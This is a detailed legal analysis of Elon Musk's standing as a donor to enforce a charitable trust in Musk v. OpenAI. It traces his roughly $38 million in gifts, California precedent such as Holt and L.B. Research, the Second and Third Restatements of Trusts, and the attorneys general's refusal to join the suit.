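# Musk's Standing as a Donor to Enforce a Charitable Trust in Musk v. OpenAI

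## Musk's gifts to OpenAI and the law on who may enforce a charitable gift

In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Oakland, California, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of breaking the terms on which he had given it about $38 million when it was a nonprofit. One of his main claims was breach of charitable trust, which raised the question of whether a donor may sue a charity that strays from the purpose of a gift, or whether only the state attorney general may do so. Traditionally, the donor may not. Musk's case tested how far that rule still applies in California.

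### What Musk gave

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. It was a Delaware nonprofit corporation headquartered in California, and the split between the two states later became another point of dispute. OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment (a request to rule without a trial), quoted the purpose in the original certificate of incorporation. The corporation was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

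The trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers (2026), gives the fullest account of the money in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* and treats the figures as undisputed. Musk paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, plus $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent starting in September 2016. Subtracting the rent from the $38 million total leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. This is consistent with the quarterly payments lasting about a year, according to Courthouse News' trial report, *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. They stopped in 2017, while the founders were arguing over whether to set up a for-profit company. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent, including just under $10 million after he left. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020. He told the jury that he stopped because he no longer trusted Altman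 after OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft.

None of this money went directly from Musk to OpenAI. At first OpenAI had no tax exemption, and it told Musk to give through YC.org, its fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt charity that receives donations for a project that is not yet exempt itself. Once OpenAI had its own exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in, and the sponsor then owns it. The donor may advise where the money should go but cannot give orders. Neither side found a case in which YC.org or the funds had failed to pass on Musk's money. OpenAI nevertheless argued that Musk had no remaining legal connection to the money because he had given it through intermediaries.

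OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, which puts Musk's share at 29 per cent. Musk claimed in a court filing, reported by Business Recorder, that he gave 60 per cent of the "early seed funding", which presumably covers a shorter period.

Some accounts give totals larger than $38 million. In March 2023 Musk complained publicly about what had become of his $100 million donation (Mollman, 2023). In his first lawsuit a year later, which he filed in state court and then withdrew, he put his contributions at more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020 (Michigan Public, 2024). Gonzalez Rogers did not reconcile that figure with the later $38 million. The most likely explanation is that the $44 million alleged in the complaint fell to $38 million once both sides had exchanged evidence. Musk also gave Teslas to four OpenAI employees and testified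 that he paid full price for them, but these gifts in kind cannot account for the $6 million difference.

The $100 million seems to include non-monetary contributions. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said under cross-examination that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, then conceded, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." OpenAI's lawyer was contrasting that sum with a $1 billion pledge from 2015. Bloomberg describes the pledge as Musk's, but according to OpenAI's own motion, the founding announcement attributed it to the donors as a group. The cash is what matters for the charitable trust claim, because a trust needs property and OpenAI cited California authority that knowledge, skill and labour do not qualify.

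A donor's rights, if any, depend heavily on the terms of the gift. Large donors and charities usually set those terms down in a written gift agreement, which states what the money is for and what happens if the charity spends it on something else. Musk never produced one. His case at first relied on a "Founding Agreement", but Fortune (2024) reported in October that he had failed to produce that either and had argued that the certificate of incorporation reflected it.

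### Charitable trusts and standing

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, gives property to a trustee to hold and use on stated terms. A trust with a charitable purpose is a charitable trust. California courts look for three elements: an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose.

OpenAI, Inc. was a corporation rather than a trust, but courts apply much of trust law to charitable corporations. The California Supreme Court held in 1953 that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are subject to a charitable trust for the purposes in its articles. Every gift to such a charity is therefore trust money in a loose sense, but a restricted gift is one the donor makes for a specific purpose. Under the tax authorities' instructions for charities, a gift counts as restricted only if its limits are tighter than those already in the charity's articles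 or bylaws. If a donor writes a cheque for "your general work", the board may spend the money on anything within the charity's mission.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. Even a donor who is right about the facts can lose at the outset if the claim belongs to someone else. Because Musk sued in federal court, he had to meet two standing requirements, which Gonzalez Rogers considered separately. Article III of the US Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to have a real injury that the court can remedy. State law determines whether this kind of person may bring this kind of claim. A donor with an obvious injury still fails if the state reserves the claim to its attorney general, and a resident with no injury cannot sue in federal court even if state law lets every resident sue every charity.

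### Why the attorney general

A private trust has named beneficiaries, such as the donor's grandchildren, who have good reason to watch the trustee. A charitable trust benefits the public, so no single future patient can claim that a hospital's research fund belongs to her, and few people would pay for a lawsuit whose proceeds go to everybody. English and American law therefore made the attorney general responsible for enforcing charitable trusts on the public's behalf, a practice that goes back to the early common law. There was also a fear that charities would spend their donations on lawyers if anyone who might benefit from them could sue.

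Donors also lacked standing to enforce a charitable gift, on the view that a person who has given money away no longer has a say in it. In CALI's law casebook, *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* states that a donor has no authority to enforce a charitable trust unless the trust provides otherwise. It gives the example of a suit against Yale University by a settlor's heir, some alumni donors and some students, which the trial court dismissed for lack of standing. When Musk first sued, the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser told Fortune (2024) that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring such a suit, and that she was unsure Musk was the person to raise the claim.

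A private person who lacks standing under this rule has long been able to sue in the state's name, as a relator, if the attorney general agrees. A relator relies on the state's right to sue and so does not need standing of their own. The attorney general can refuse, as California's did when Musk applied.

### *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*

California's leading case on private enforcement, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, arose from such a refusal. Traynor (1964) wrote the California Supreme Court's majority opinion in the case, a dispute over the future of a medical school.

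The college had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopaths in California held the same unlimited licence as other doctors, but their training emphasized the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. In May 1961 the college's board resolved to carry out its part of an agreement between the state's medical and osteopathic associations. The college would drop "osteopathic" from its name, become the California College of Medicine and seek approval as an ordinary medical school. That November the board promised to help remove the distinction between osteopaths and other doctors. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. They alleged that the college held more than $1.5 million in trust for osteopathic education, that it had solicited donations and research grants on that basis, and that the majority was about to use the money for a different purpose.

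The attorney general was also a defendant. He had reviewed the plan, concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and declined to make the three trustees relators. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, ruling that the three had no capacity to sue and that their complaint showed no threatened breach.

The Supreme Court reversed on both points. Traynor reasoned that California's statutes required the attorney general to act when a charity broke its trust, but did not stop anyone else from acting. He also thought the attorney general should not be the only enforcer. An attorney general might never hear of misconduct, or might not know the charity well enough to see what it means, and with all his other duties he might sue only when the harm to the public is serious. Traynor thought the case proved this. The attorney general had pleaded that he had no information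 on whether the college was diverting its assets, and had decided against suing because the changes would not harm the public. This was the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if the public would benefit from another use.

Traynor answered the concern about harassment by quoting the legal scholar Karst, who wrote that trustees are "few in number and charged with the duty of managing the charity's affairs". The attorney general would be a party to any suit they brought and could still speak for the public. The majority trustees seemed to concede that a minority trustee of a true charitable trust might sue, but they argued that the board members of a charitable corporation were only employees of the corporation, which was itself the trustee. Traynor saw no sound reason for the distinction, since in both cases a few people run the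 charity and owe it the same duties.

Traynor's opinion allowed the suit to proceed but left for trial the factual question of whether teaching ordinary medicine would betray the college's purpose. Justice McComb dissented. He read the statute as giving only the attorney general the power to sue, and he cited a 1954 appeal decision that had reached the same conclusion and that the legislature had left in place for ten years.

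The passage in *Holt* that mattered most to Musk was not necessary to the court's decision. Traynor wrote that donors who have specified a charitable use for their gifts have an interest, as the public does, in how the charity spends its money. No donor was suing in *Holt*, so the remark was not binding. Traynor also did not say that donors may enforce that interest themselves; in context, he was giving one of the reasons why the attorney general needs help. The remark is in tension with an earlier page of the opinion, where he quoted the court's own older statement that only a person with a definite interest in the property may object to its use. Such a person had to be a trustee, a beneficiary, or someone with a reversionary interest, meaning a retained right to get the property back. Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* therefore quoted *Holt*.

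Musk could not sue on the same basis as the three trustees, who were on their charity's board when they sued. By the time he sued, he had been off OpenAI's board for six years, so any right he had to sue had to come from his gifts.

### Two versions of the rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, has changed its position on whether a settlor, the donor who creates a charitable trust, may sue to enforce it. The Institute publishes the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law that courts often follow but are not bound by. Section 391 of the second edition (1959) allows suits by the attorney general or another public officer, by a co-trustee, and by a person with a special interest in enforcement, "but not by persons who have no special interest or by the settlor". It also bars suits by the settlor's heirs and next of kin. Section 94(2) of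 the third edition (2012) keeps public officers, trustees and holders of a special interest, and adds settlors, allowing suits "by a settlor, or by another person who has a special interest".

The word "another" in the 2012 text places the settlor among the people who have a special interest, and the institute's own comment on the section states this explicitly. The comment justifies the rule as respecting the reasonable expectations of settlors and donors and improving enforcement. It also calls the rule a "departure from the general insistence of traditional trust doctrine", a phrase that OpenAI quoted in support of its position. *Holt* had relied on the 1959 version, and the main legal dispute over Musk's right to sue became whether California had since moved to the 2012 version.

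An example shows how much hangs on it. Suppose a donor gives a California hospital $1 million. She might attach no terms. She might give it for medical research, or give it for medical research on condition that the money comes back to her if the hospital uses it for anything else. The hospital then spends the million on a new car park. The attorney general can step in whatever the terms were, if the hospital has broken a duty, and after *Holt* so can dissenting members of the hospital's board. The donor's own position varies:

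| Terms of the gift | Second Restatement, section 391 | Rule requiring a reversionary interest | Third Restatement, section 94(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Donor cannot sue | Donor cannot sue | Donor cannot sue |
| For medical research | Donor cannot sue | Donor cannot sue | Donor can sue |
| For medical research, with a right of return | Donor can probably sue, because of the right of return | Donor can sue | Donor can sue |

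With no terms she loses even under the Third Restatement, because of how it defines a trust. A comment to its section 28 explains that an outright gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift to support medical research does. Without a trust there is no settlor, and section 94(2) has nothing to apply to. (A car park may in any case be a perfectly proper use of unrestricted money.)

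A donor with a right of return can sue even under the Second Restatement, which, read literally, bars every settlor from suing to enforce a charitable trust. A donor who may get back the million dollars she gave a hospital has her own interest in how the hospital spends it, and she can sue based on that interest rather than her status as settlor. Gonzalez Rogers noted that California courts had long let settlors with a special interest do so.

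The Third Restatement therefore changes the result only for the plain research gift. According to OpenAI, Musk had expressly disclaimed any reversionary interest in his donations, which would rule out the bottom row. OpenAI described his $38 million as money for its general purposes, which would put it in the top row. Musk said he had given it to an organisation that was to stay nonprofit and open source, which would put it in the middle row.

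## The first rulings and the attorneys general's refusal to join, 2024 to 2025

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing, without explanation. On 5 August he sued again in federal court with a much broader complaint. Fortune counted 14 alleged offences, up from four, and quoted a tax law specialist, Luís Calderón Gómez, who thought the change might improve Musk's chances.

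In November Musk expanded the complaint again, to 107 pages and 26 claims. He was joined as a plaintiff by xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of his businesses. The new defendants included Microsoft and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Musk wanted Bonta to join as a plaintiff, but Bonta had not replied, so Musk's lawyers listed him as a defendant instead.

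### Claims for the donor and claims for the charity

Musk said he had given money on the promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and he sued over his own loss for breach of charitable trust, breach of contract, fraud and unjust enrichment. He and Zilis also brought derivative claims, meaning claims on behalf of an organisation over harm to it, which accused Altman and Brockman of self-dealing and of breaching their duties to OpenAI, Inc. xAI's main claims were about competition and did not involve the gifts.

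Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code limits who may bring a self-dealing claim for a charity. The attorney general may sue, and if the attorney general is a party to the case, so may the corporation, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer or a relator. Musk had stopped being a member of OpenAI, Inc. in February 2018, and Zilis in March 2023. Neither was a director or officer, and Bonta had not made either of them a relator. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim in March 2025 because former members do not qualify. Two months later, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed the other derivative claims for the same reasons.

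The main claims against OpenAI stood as follows after the two orders:

| Claim | Whose loss | Result by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Musk's, as donor | Went ahead |
| Fraud, constructive fraud, implied contract, unjust enrichment | Musk's, as donor | Went ahead |
| Express contract | Musk's, as donor | Dismissed, because the emails did not amount to one |
| False advertising under California law | Musk's, as donor | Dismissed, because Musk had helped write the statements he complained of |
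| Self-dealing and breach of fiduciary duty | OpenAI, Inc.'s | Dismissed, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members |

OpenAI also argued that the fraud claim missed the three-year time limit, since Altman had emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers would not dismiss the claim on that ground at that stage, because the email was not about OpenAI, Inc., the company at the centre of the alleged promises. In October 2025 Musk had to choose between his implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, and he chose unjust enrichment. That left four claims against OpenAI in the first phase of the case, including breach of charitable trust.

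### The order of 4 March 2025

Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would restrain OpenAI until the case was over. They wanted OpenAI to stop discouraging its investors from funding rivals, sharing board members with Microsoft, converting to a for-profit, and doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Only the request about the conversion rested on the charitable trust.

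To get an injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he will otherwise suffer harm no later remedy can repair, and that the balance of equities (roughly, fairness between the two sides) and the public interest favour him. Musk's evidence that he was likely to win was mostly emails. In June 2015 Altman had proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop paying unless the others committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. There was no contract or gift document. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and called Musk's likelihood of success a "toss-up".

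On the other three points she was much closer to Musk's position, but only assuming a trust existed. If it did and OpenAI was breaching it, the balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. Preventing the breach would also be in the public interest. She agreed that using the public's money, in the form of tax deductions, to help pay for a nonprofit's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm. That harm falls more on taxpayers than on Musk, and preventing such harm is part of an attorney general's job. In a footnote she added that Musk had undermined his own claim of irreparable harm by offering, the week after the hearing, to buy all of OpenAI's assets with other investors for $97.375 billion.

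Federal courts in California also apply a more lenient test, under which a plaintiff needs only "serious questions" on the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favor. A toss-up would seem to qualify as a serious question, but the test did not help Musk. Gonzalez Rogers treated the remaining factors as "derivative of, and dependent on, the first", since OpenAI could not have breached a trust that did not exist. She instead offered an early trial on the conversion in autumn 2025, because the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 she split the claims into two phases, and the first trial moved to spring 2026.

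### What the toss-up was about

OpenAI had also argued that Musk lacked standing to bring the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers addressed this in footnote 11 of the same order (docket entry 121), which her January 2026 ruling quotes. She wrote that because Musk had not been affiliated with OpenAI for several years, his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She noted the difference between the Second and Third Restatements, pointed to the California authorities that follow the Third, and found his standing "sufficient as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction".

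The footnote is brief and cites none of the California authorities, and its finding was only "for purposes of this motion". But the judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss on the issue and said that it needed no further briefing. Her May order resolved the charitable trust claim in one sentence that referred back to footnote 11.

Musk therefore had standing in March 2025, but he had not shown that a trust probably existed. Standing depended on whether someone who creates a charitable trust (a settlor) may sue to enforce it. Whether Musk's emails and payments had created one was a separate question, and it was a toss-up. A hospital donor, for example, could persuade a court that settlors may sue and still lose at trial if nothing she wrote to the hospital restricted the gift.

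Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing for the preliminary injunction motion and still put his chances at about even. Many commentators misread the order and reported that standing was the toss-up. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the judge had found Musk's standing uncertain and would have thought the injunction justified if it had been clear. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that if Musk had standing, his chance of winning on the merits was "definitely over 75%". *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also disputed this reading, arguing that standing had decided other parts of the order but not the judge's estimate of Musk's chances.

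Standing and the existence of a trust were easy to confuse in this order. Lack of standing defeated the requests about shared board members and self-dealing, and Musk's own part of the request about investors. Gonzalez Rogers called standing a "threshold inquiry" in one part of the order and the existence of a trust "the threshold question" in another. The two issues are also connected. Meyer (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that Musk would have no standing if his donations had not created a trust. That is ultimately correct, but a court deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so it can accept a donor's standing before anyone has proved that the trust exists.

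Joseph Grundfest's reading was closer to the ruling's text. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he understood the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Meyer that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert, any more than a parent can choose a grown child's career. She asked whether Altman's reply to Musk's threat in 2017 created a valid claim or was only "an illusory promise". California's test for a charitable trust is easier to meet than Tewari's because it requires an intention to create a trust, not a contract. But intention is hard to prove from friendly emails, so her doubt is reasonable.

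Michael Dorff of UCLA nevertheless thought the order was a big win for Musk. He told Lovely that a pending trial was a serious obstacle to the conversion, partly because OpenAI's directors could be personally liable if they went ahead and a court later found they had breached their duties. Dorff also thought OpenAI would have trouble defending a change of purpose. A charity is only supposed to change its purpose once the old one is defunct, as the March of Dimes did after polio was nearly eradicated, and OpenAI's purpose of safe AI for the benefit of humanity is not defunct.

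### California refuses, twice

Delaware and California were already looking into OpenAI by then. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that California, as part of its own investigation, wrote to OpenAI on 6 December to ask how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. California cited the clauses in OpenAI's articles that irrevocably dedicate its assets to charity.

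On 30 December Jennings filed a brief in Musk's case as an amicus curiae, a non-party that offers the court information or argument. She told the court that Delaware was watching and investigating the transition, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk's side welcomed this but called it late. They also argued, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), that Delaware's investigation could not protect the plaintiffs' interests in any case.

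Musk and Zilis had asked California to make them relators so that they could sue in the state's name. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, refused by letter on 14 April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes her reasons. She did not think the request served the public interest of Californians, and it appeared to her that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use." She also wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI gave the letter to the court the next day.

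The suspicion about Musk's motives came from his $97 billion bid for OpenAI. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer said the attorney general's office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. Musk's lawyers asked the office to reconsider and told Gonzalez Rogers that they might challenge the refusal in state court. In June, Noble answered that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

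### The coalition's petition and OpenAI's reply

Five days before the first refusal, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue OpenAI himself. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relied on the rule that all of a charity's assets are held in trust for its stated purposes, so it did not depend on Musk's gifts. It argued that California could act because OpenAI, Inc., though a Delaware corporation, had its headquarters and main activities in California.

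The petitioners conceded that the 2019 move of staff and technology into a for-profit subsidiary had been technically acceptable, because the nonprofit's board stayed in control. They argued that the board had since been shown to lack real control, because when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision reversed. OpenAI had also removed the commitment to open source from its stated purposes. The petitioners said that spending money donated before that change on the new mission was a breach of trust. If they were right, this would presumably apply to Musk's early gifts too. They wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, determine the full value of the charitable assets, and move them to an independent nonprofit, as California had required when nonprofit health providers became companies in the 1990s.

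OpenAI changed its plan before it replied, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission.

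In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, dated 15 May 2025, OpenAI said that the petition rested on misconceptions because there was no plan to convert the nonprofit. This was a little unfair to the petitioners, who had objected to the plan as it stood in April. OpenAI argued that even if all its assets were held for charity, those assets were now mainly the nonprofit's shares in the business, which nobody had diverted. It also argued that the nonprofit had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019, and that the 1990s precedents rested on a statute about health facilities. It declined to discuss whether California or Delaware law applied, and mentioned Musk's gifts only to say that the courts were still considering whether his "indirect donations" had created an enforceable trust.

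### The October 2025 terms and the donor's claim

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead. State AG Report's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes how Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, checked that the pursuit of profit would not dilute the safety mission, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that it would be treated fairly when it exchanged its old stake for a new one. She then issued a Statement of No Objection. California worked with her on the review and also obtained commitments on safety and oversight. In a statement published by Delaware News (2025), Jennings promised to keep holding OpenAI to its responsibilities. Her office described its role as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

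California's refusals did little legal damage to Musk's claim as a donor. They settled only that he could not sue on the state's behalf, which ended his chance of reviving the self-dealing claim as a relator. Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable trust claim continue two weeks after the first refusal. Noble's main objection was that Musk had a personal stake, which a relator should not have but a donor suing in his own name needs. The stake that troubled her, though, was his bid for the charity's assets, and OpenAI had a fair point that if donors could sue, a competitor who had just made such a bid could enforce the trust without the state's permission.

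It is harder to say whether the episode supports Traynor's argument in *Holt* that attorneys general need help. Both attorneys general were attentive. Delaware's review lasted a year, and OpenAI wrote in a letter that its board had decided to leave the nonprofit in control after talking to both offices. But the three things Jennings checked were about how OpenAI would be run from then on. They did not cover whether OpenAI had kept to the terms of its donors' gifts, or whether it should have kept releasing its technology as open source. A donor who had given money for open-source research would get nothing from the governance terms and would have to bring their own claim.

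## The January 2026 ruling that a donor may sue

On 17 October 2025 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's four remaining claims against it without a trial. Its motion first challenged his standing as a donor, which she had accepted in March for the purposes of an earlier motion. According to OpenAI's motion, Musk based his standing on three sources of California law: the common law of charitable trusts (the rules judges have developed case by case), section 5142 of the Corporations Code, and section 17510.8 of the Business and Professions Code. OpenAI argued that none of them would give him standing even if he had paid it directly rather than through intermediaries.

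On 7 November, Musk's lawyers responded by accusing OpenAI of using technicalities to deny him any remedy for its misconduct, according to MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI replied that he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general who had approved its restructuring, as Swift (2025) reported in *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*. On 15 January 2026, eight days after a hearing, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had standing as a settlor, through a special interest, and under section 5142. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, and the case headed for a jury trial in late April.

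### Whether a settlor may sue

OpenAI said that California had never adopted the Third Restatement's rule that a settlor may sue, and that it still followed the older rule Traynor quoted in *Holt*, under which a donor needs a reversionary interest. Musk had disclaimed any right to get his money back. OpenAI could also quote a more recent Court of Appeal decision, *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), which calls it "well established" that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot sue independently of the attorney general.

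Gonzalez Rogers saw this as an attempt to reopen her March finding. She relied on another Court of Appeal decision, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), and on California courts' use of the Third Restatement. The cases each side relied on most support its position less strongly than it claimed.

In July 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave the UCLA Foundation $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Their signed agreement required the professor to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a record of research, and entitled the donor to accounts and a short report every year. The donor sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had chosen an unqualified person over the objections of the donor and the attorney general, and had taken unearned fees from the fund. The trial court agreed with UCLA that the gift was a charitable trust and that only the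 attorney general could enforce it.

The Court of Appeal reversed. Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, held that the gift was a contract with a condition attached, not a trust. UCLA owned the money outright but would lose it if it broke the terms. A party to a contract may sue to enforce it, which decided the appeal. Vogel added that the court would have reversed even if the gift had been a trust, because the attorney general's power "does not in this type of case deprive the donor of standing".

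Gonzalez Rogers presented this second part as the decision. She wrote that the court had rejected UCLA's argument, and began her quotation at "on the ground that". In the original, the sentence opens with "Had we concluded otherwise", and the words just before her quotation are "we would have reversed". The donor in *L.B.* was therefore not a settlor, and Vogel's statement about trusts was not necessary to the result. The court still had a practical reason to address the question in advance. The appeal came before any evidence, so the court had to read an ambiguous agreement in the donor's favour, and Vogel warned that evidence might later show a trust. UCLA would then have raised standing again.

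OpenAI tried to distinguish *L.B.* by saying that the agreement provided for a "reversion" if UCLA broke its terms, and that this was the "type of case" Vogel meant. Gonzalez Rogers replied in footnote 7 that the money could never return to the donor, and she was right. If UCLA broke the terms, the money went to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco. If San Francisco closed its programme, the university's president would move the money to another campus, and if no campus had such a programme, the president could choose a new purpose after considering the donor's wishes. The donor therefore had no reversionary interest, though OpenAI's choice of word is understandable because the opinions in *L.B.* and *Patton* both use "revert" for money that would go to a later recipient.

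The footnote also says that Musk has "a similar advisement interest", but the comparison is weak. L.B. Research had a signed agreement that set out who could hold the chair and what would happen if UCLA appointed someone else. "This type of case" could easily mean a gift with written terms of that kind, and Musk had no such document.

*Patton* concerned three charitable remainder unitrusts that Lowell Patton and his wife funded in 2002 with minor-league baseball stock worth $2.4 million. Each trust was to pay the couple's children a percentage of its value every year, then give the remainder to charity when it ended. The lawyer who drafted the trusts named himself as one of the trustees. Patton later got the trustees removed and objected to their accounts, alleging excessive fees. The trial court would not hear his objection because the Probate Code reserves such petitions for trustees and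 beneficiaries.

Patton won his appeal. In *Patton v. Sherwood*, Yegan (2007) pointed out that the code's definition of "beneficiary" includes anyone entitled to enforce a charitable trust. Patton was entitled because the trust documents gave him the power to object to accounts and to sue for breach. The "well established" sentence states the default rule, which did not apply to him, so, like Vogel's remark, it was not necessary to the result.

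Yegan also weakened the sentence later in the same opinion. It relies on two decisions, from 1931 and 1958. When the trustees cited them against Patton, Yegan set them aside because they predated the 1983 statute that introduced the wider definition of "beneficiary". But that statute does not say who may enforce a trust, so it gives little help to a settlor who reserved no powers. The 1931 decision, *O'Hara v. Grand Lodge*, also came from the California Supreme Court and, by Yegan's description, held that a settlor lacks standing. It may have been the best authority OpenAI had, but OpenAI's motion did not cite it.

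Gonzalez Rogers did not mention *Patton*, although she could have distinguished it in a few lines. Nor did she mention two federal trial court decisions that OpenAI had cited, *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016) and *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media* (2025). The gift in *Jimirro* was better documented than Musk's. Nonprofit Issues' *Donor can't recover gift for breach of contract* reports that James Jimirro had given the Paley Center $1 million under a signed agreement to fund an annual series in his name. Neither decision bound her, but by OpenAI's account both read *L.B.*, the case she relied on most, the opposite way, holding that it does not let a donor without a reversionary interest enforce a charitable trust. She wrote that OpenAI had cited "no new case law" to show that her March finding was wrong, although *Jimirro* came out a month after that finding.

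### Whether California's adoption of the Restatement carries over

Gonzalez Rogers also argued that the Third Restatement is already part of California law. She relied mainly on the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc.* (2022). A charitable trust holds the literature and trademarks of Narcotics Anonymous, and a group calling itself the Autonomous Region sued the trustee. The Court of Appeal said that *Holt* had made the Second Restatement part of California trust law. It then applied the Third Restatement's 2012 section on enforcement, which it described as an update.

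The group lost. It was not the settlor, because the trust document gave that role to the fellowship as a whole. It could not rely on a special interest either, because the trust was revocable, and settlors who can revoke a trust already have a way to supervise it. The case did not raise the question of whether the settlor of an irrevocable trust may sue, so OpenAI was right that the decision does not endorse the 2012 change. The other cases Gonzalez Rogers cited are no more specific. In one of them, *Carne v. Worthington* (2016), the court said that California courts "may look to" the Third Restatement "for guidance", which does not require them to follow it.

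The step from *Holt* to the 2012 rule is the weakest part of the order. *Holt* relied on section 391 of the Second Restatement, which expressly excludes settlors. If *Holt* made that section California law, it also adopted the exclusion, and following the Third Restatement, which lets settlors sue, reverses California's rule. Gonzalez Rogers answered that OpenAI had found no case requiring California to adopt the Third Restatement "provision-by-provision". But if adoption were automatic, the American Law Institute could overturn a state's precedents by publishing a new edition. The Probate Code does leave trust law open to change, but its official comment, which the Court of Appeal quoted and Gonzalez Rogers repeated, refers to evolving rules that courts develop, and no California court had developed this one.

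As a federal judge deciding a question of state law, she had to follow the state's highest court or, if that court had not ruled on the point, predict what it would do. A decision by one of the state's intermediate appeal courts is strong evidence of that, and a federal judge should depart from it only if other evidence shows that the highest court would disagree. Remarks that were not necessary to a decision carry less weight. OpenAI described the duty more strictly, quoting a federal decision that a court must apply existing law "without predicting potential changes in that law". Under either standard, *L.B.* and *Patton* did not bind her because neither decided the point, but she should have explained why she preferred one to the other.

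She could have made a reasonable prediction in Musk's favour. Traynor did not need to adopt the exclusion of settlors in *Holt* along with the rest of section 391, and his remark about donors' interest in their gifts weighs against that exclusion. He was also willing to let "other responsible individuals" help the attorney general, and his concern about harassment was mostly about the general public. Donors who restrict their gifts are a much smaller group, and a charity can usually identify them. Three appeal judges in *L.B.* said they would let such a donor sue, and the California Supreme Court declined to review the case. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law article about donors' standing in California, described *L.B.* as what appeared to be "the beginning of a change". In *Autonomous Region*, the Court of Appeal treated the section that now includes settlors as current.

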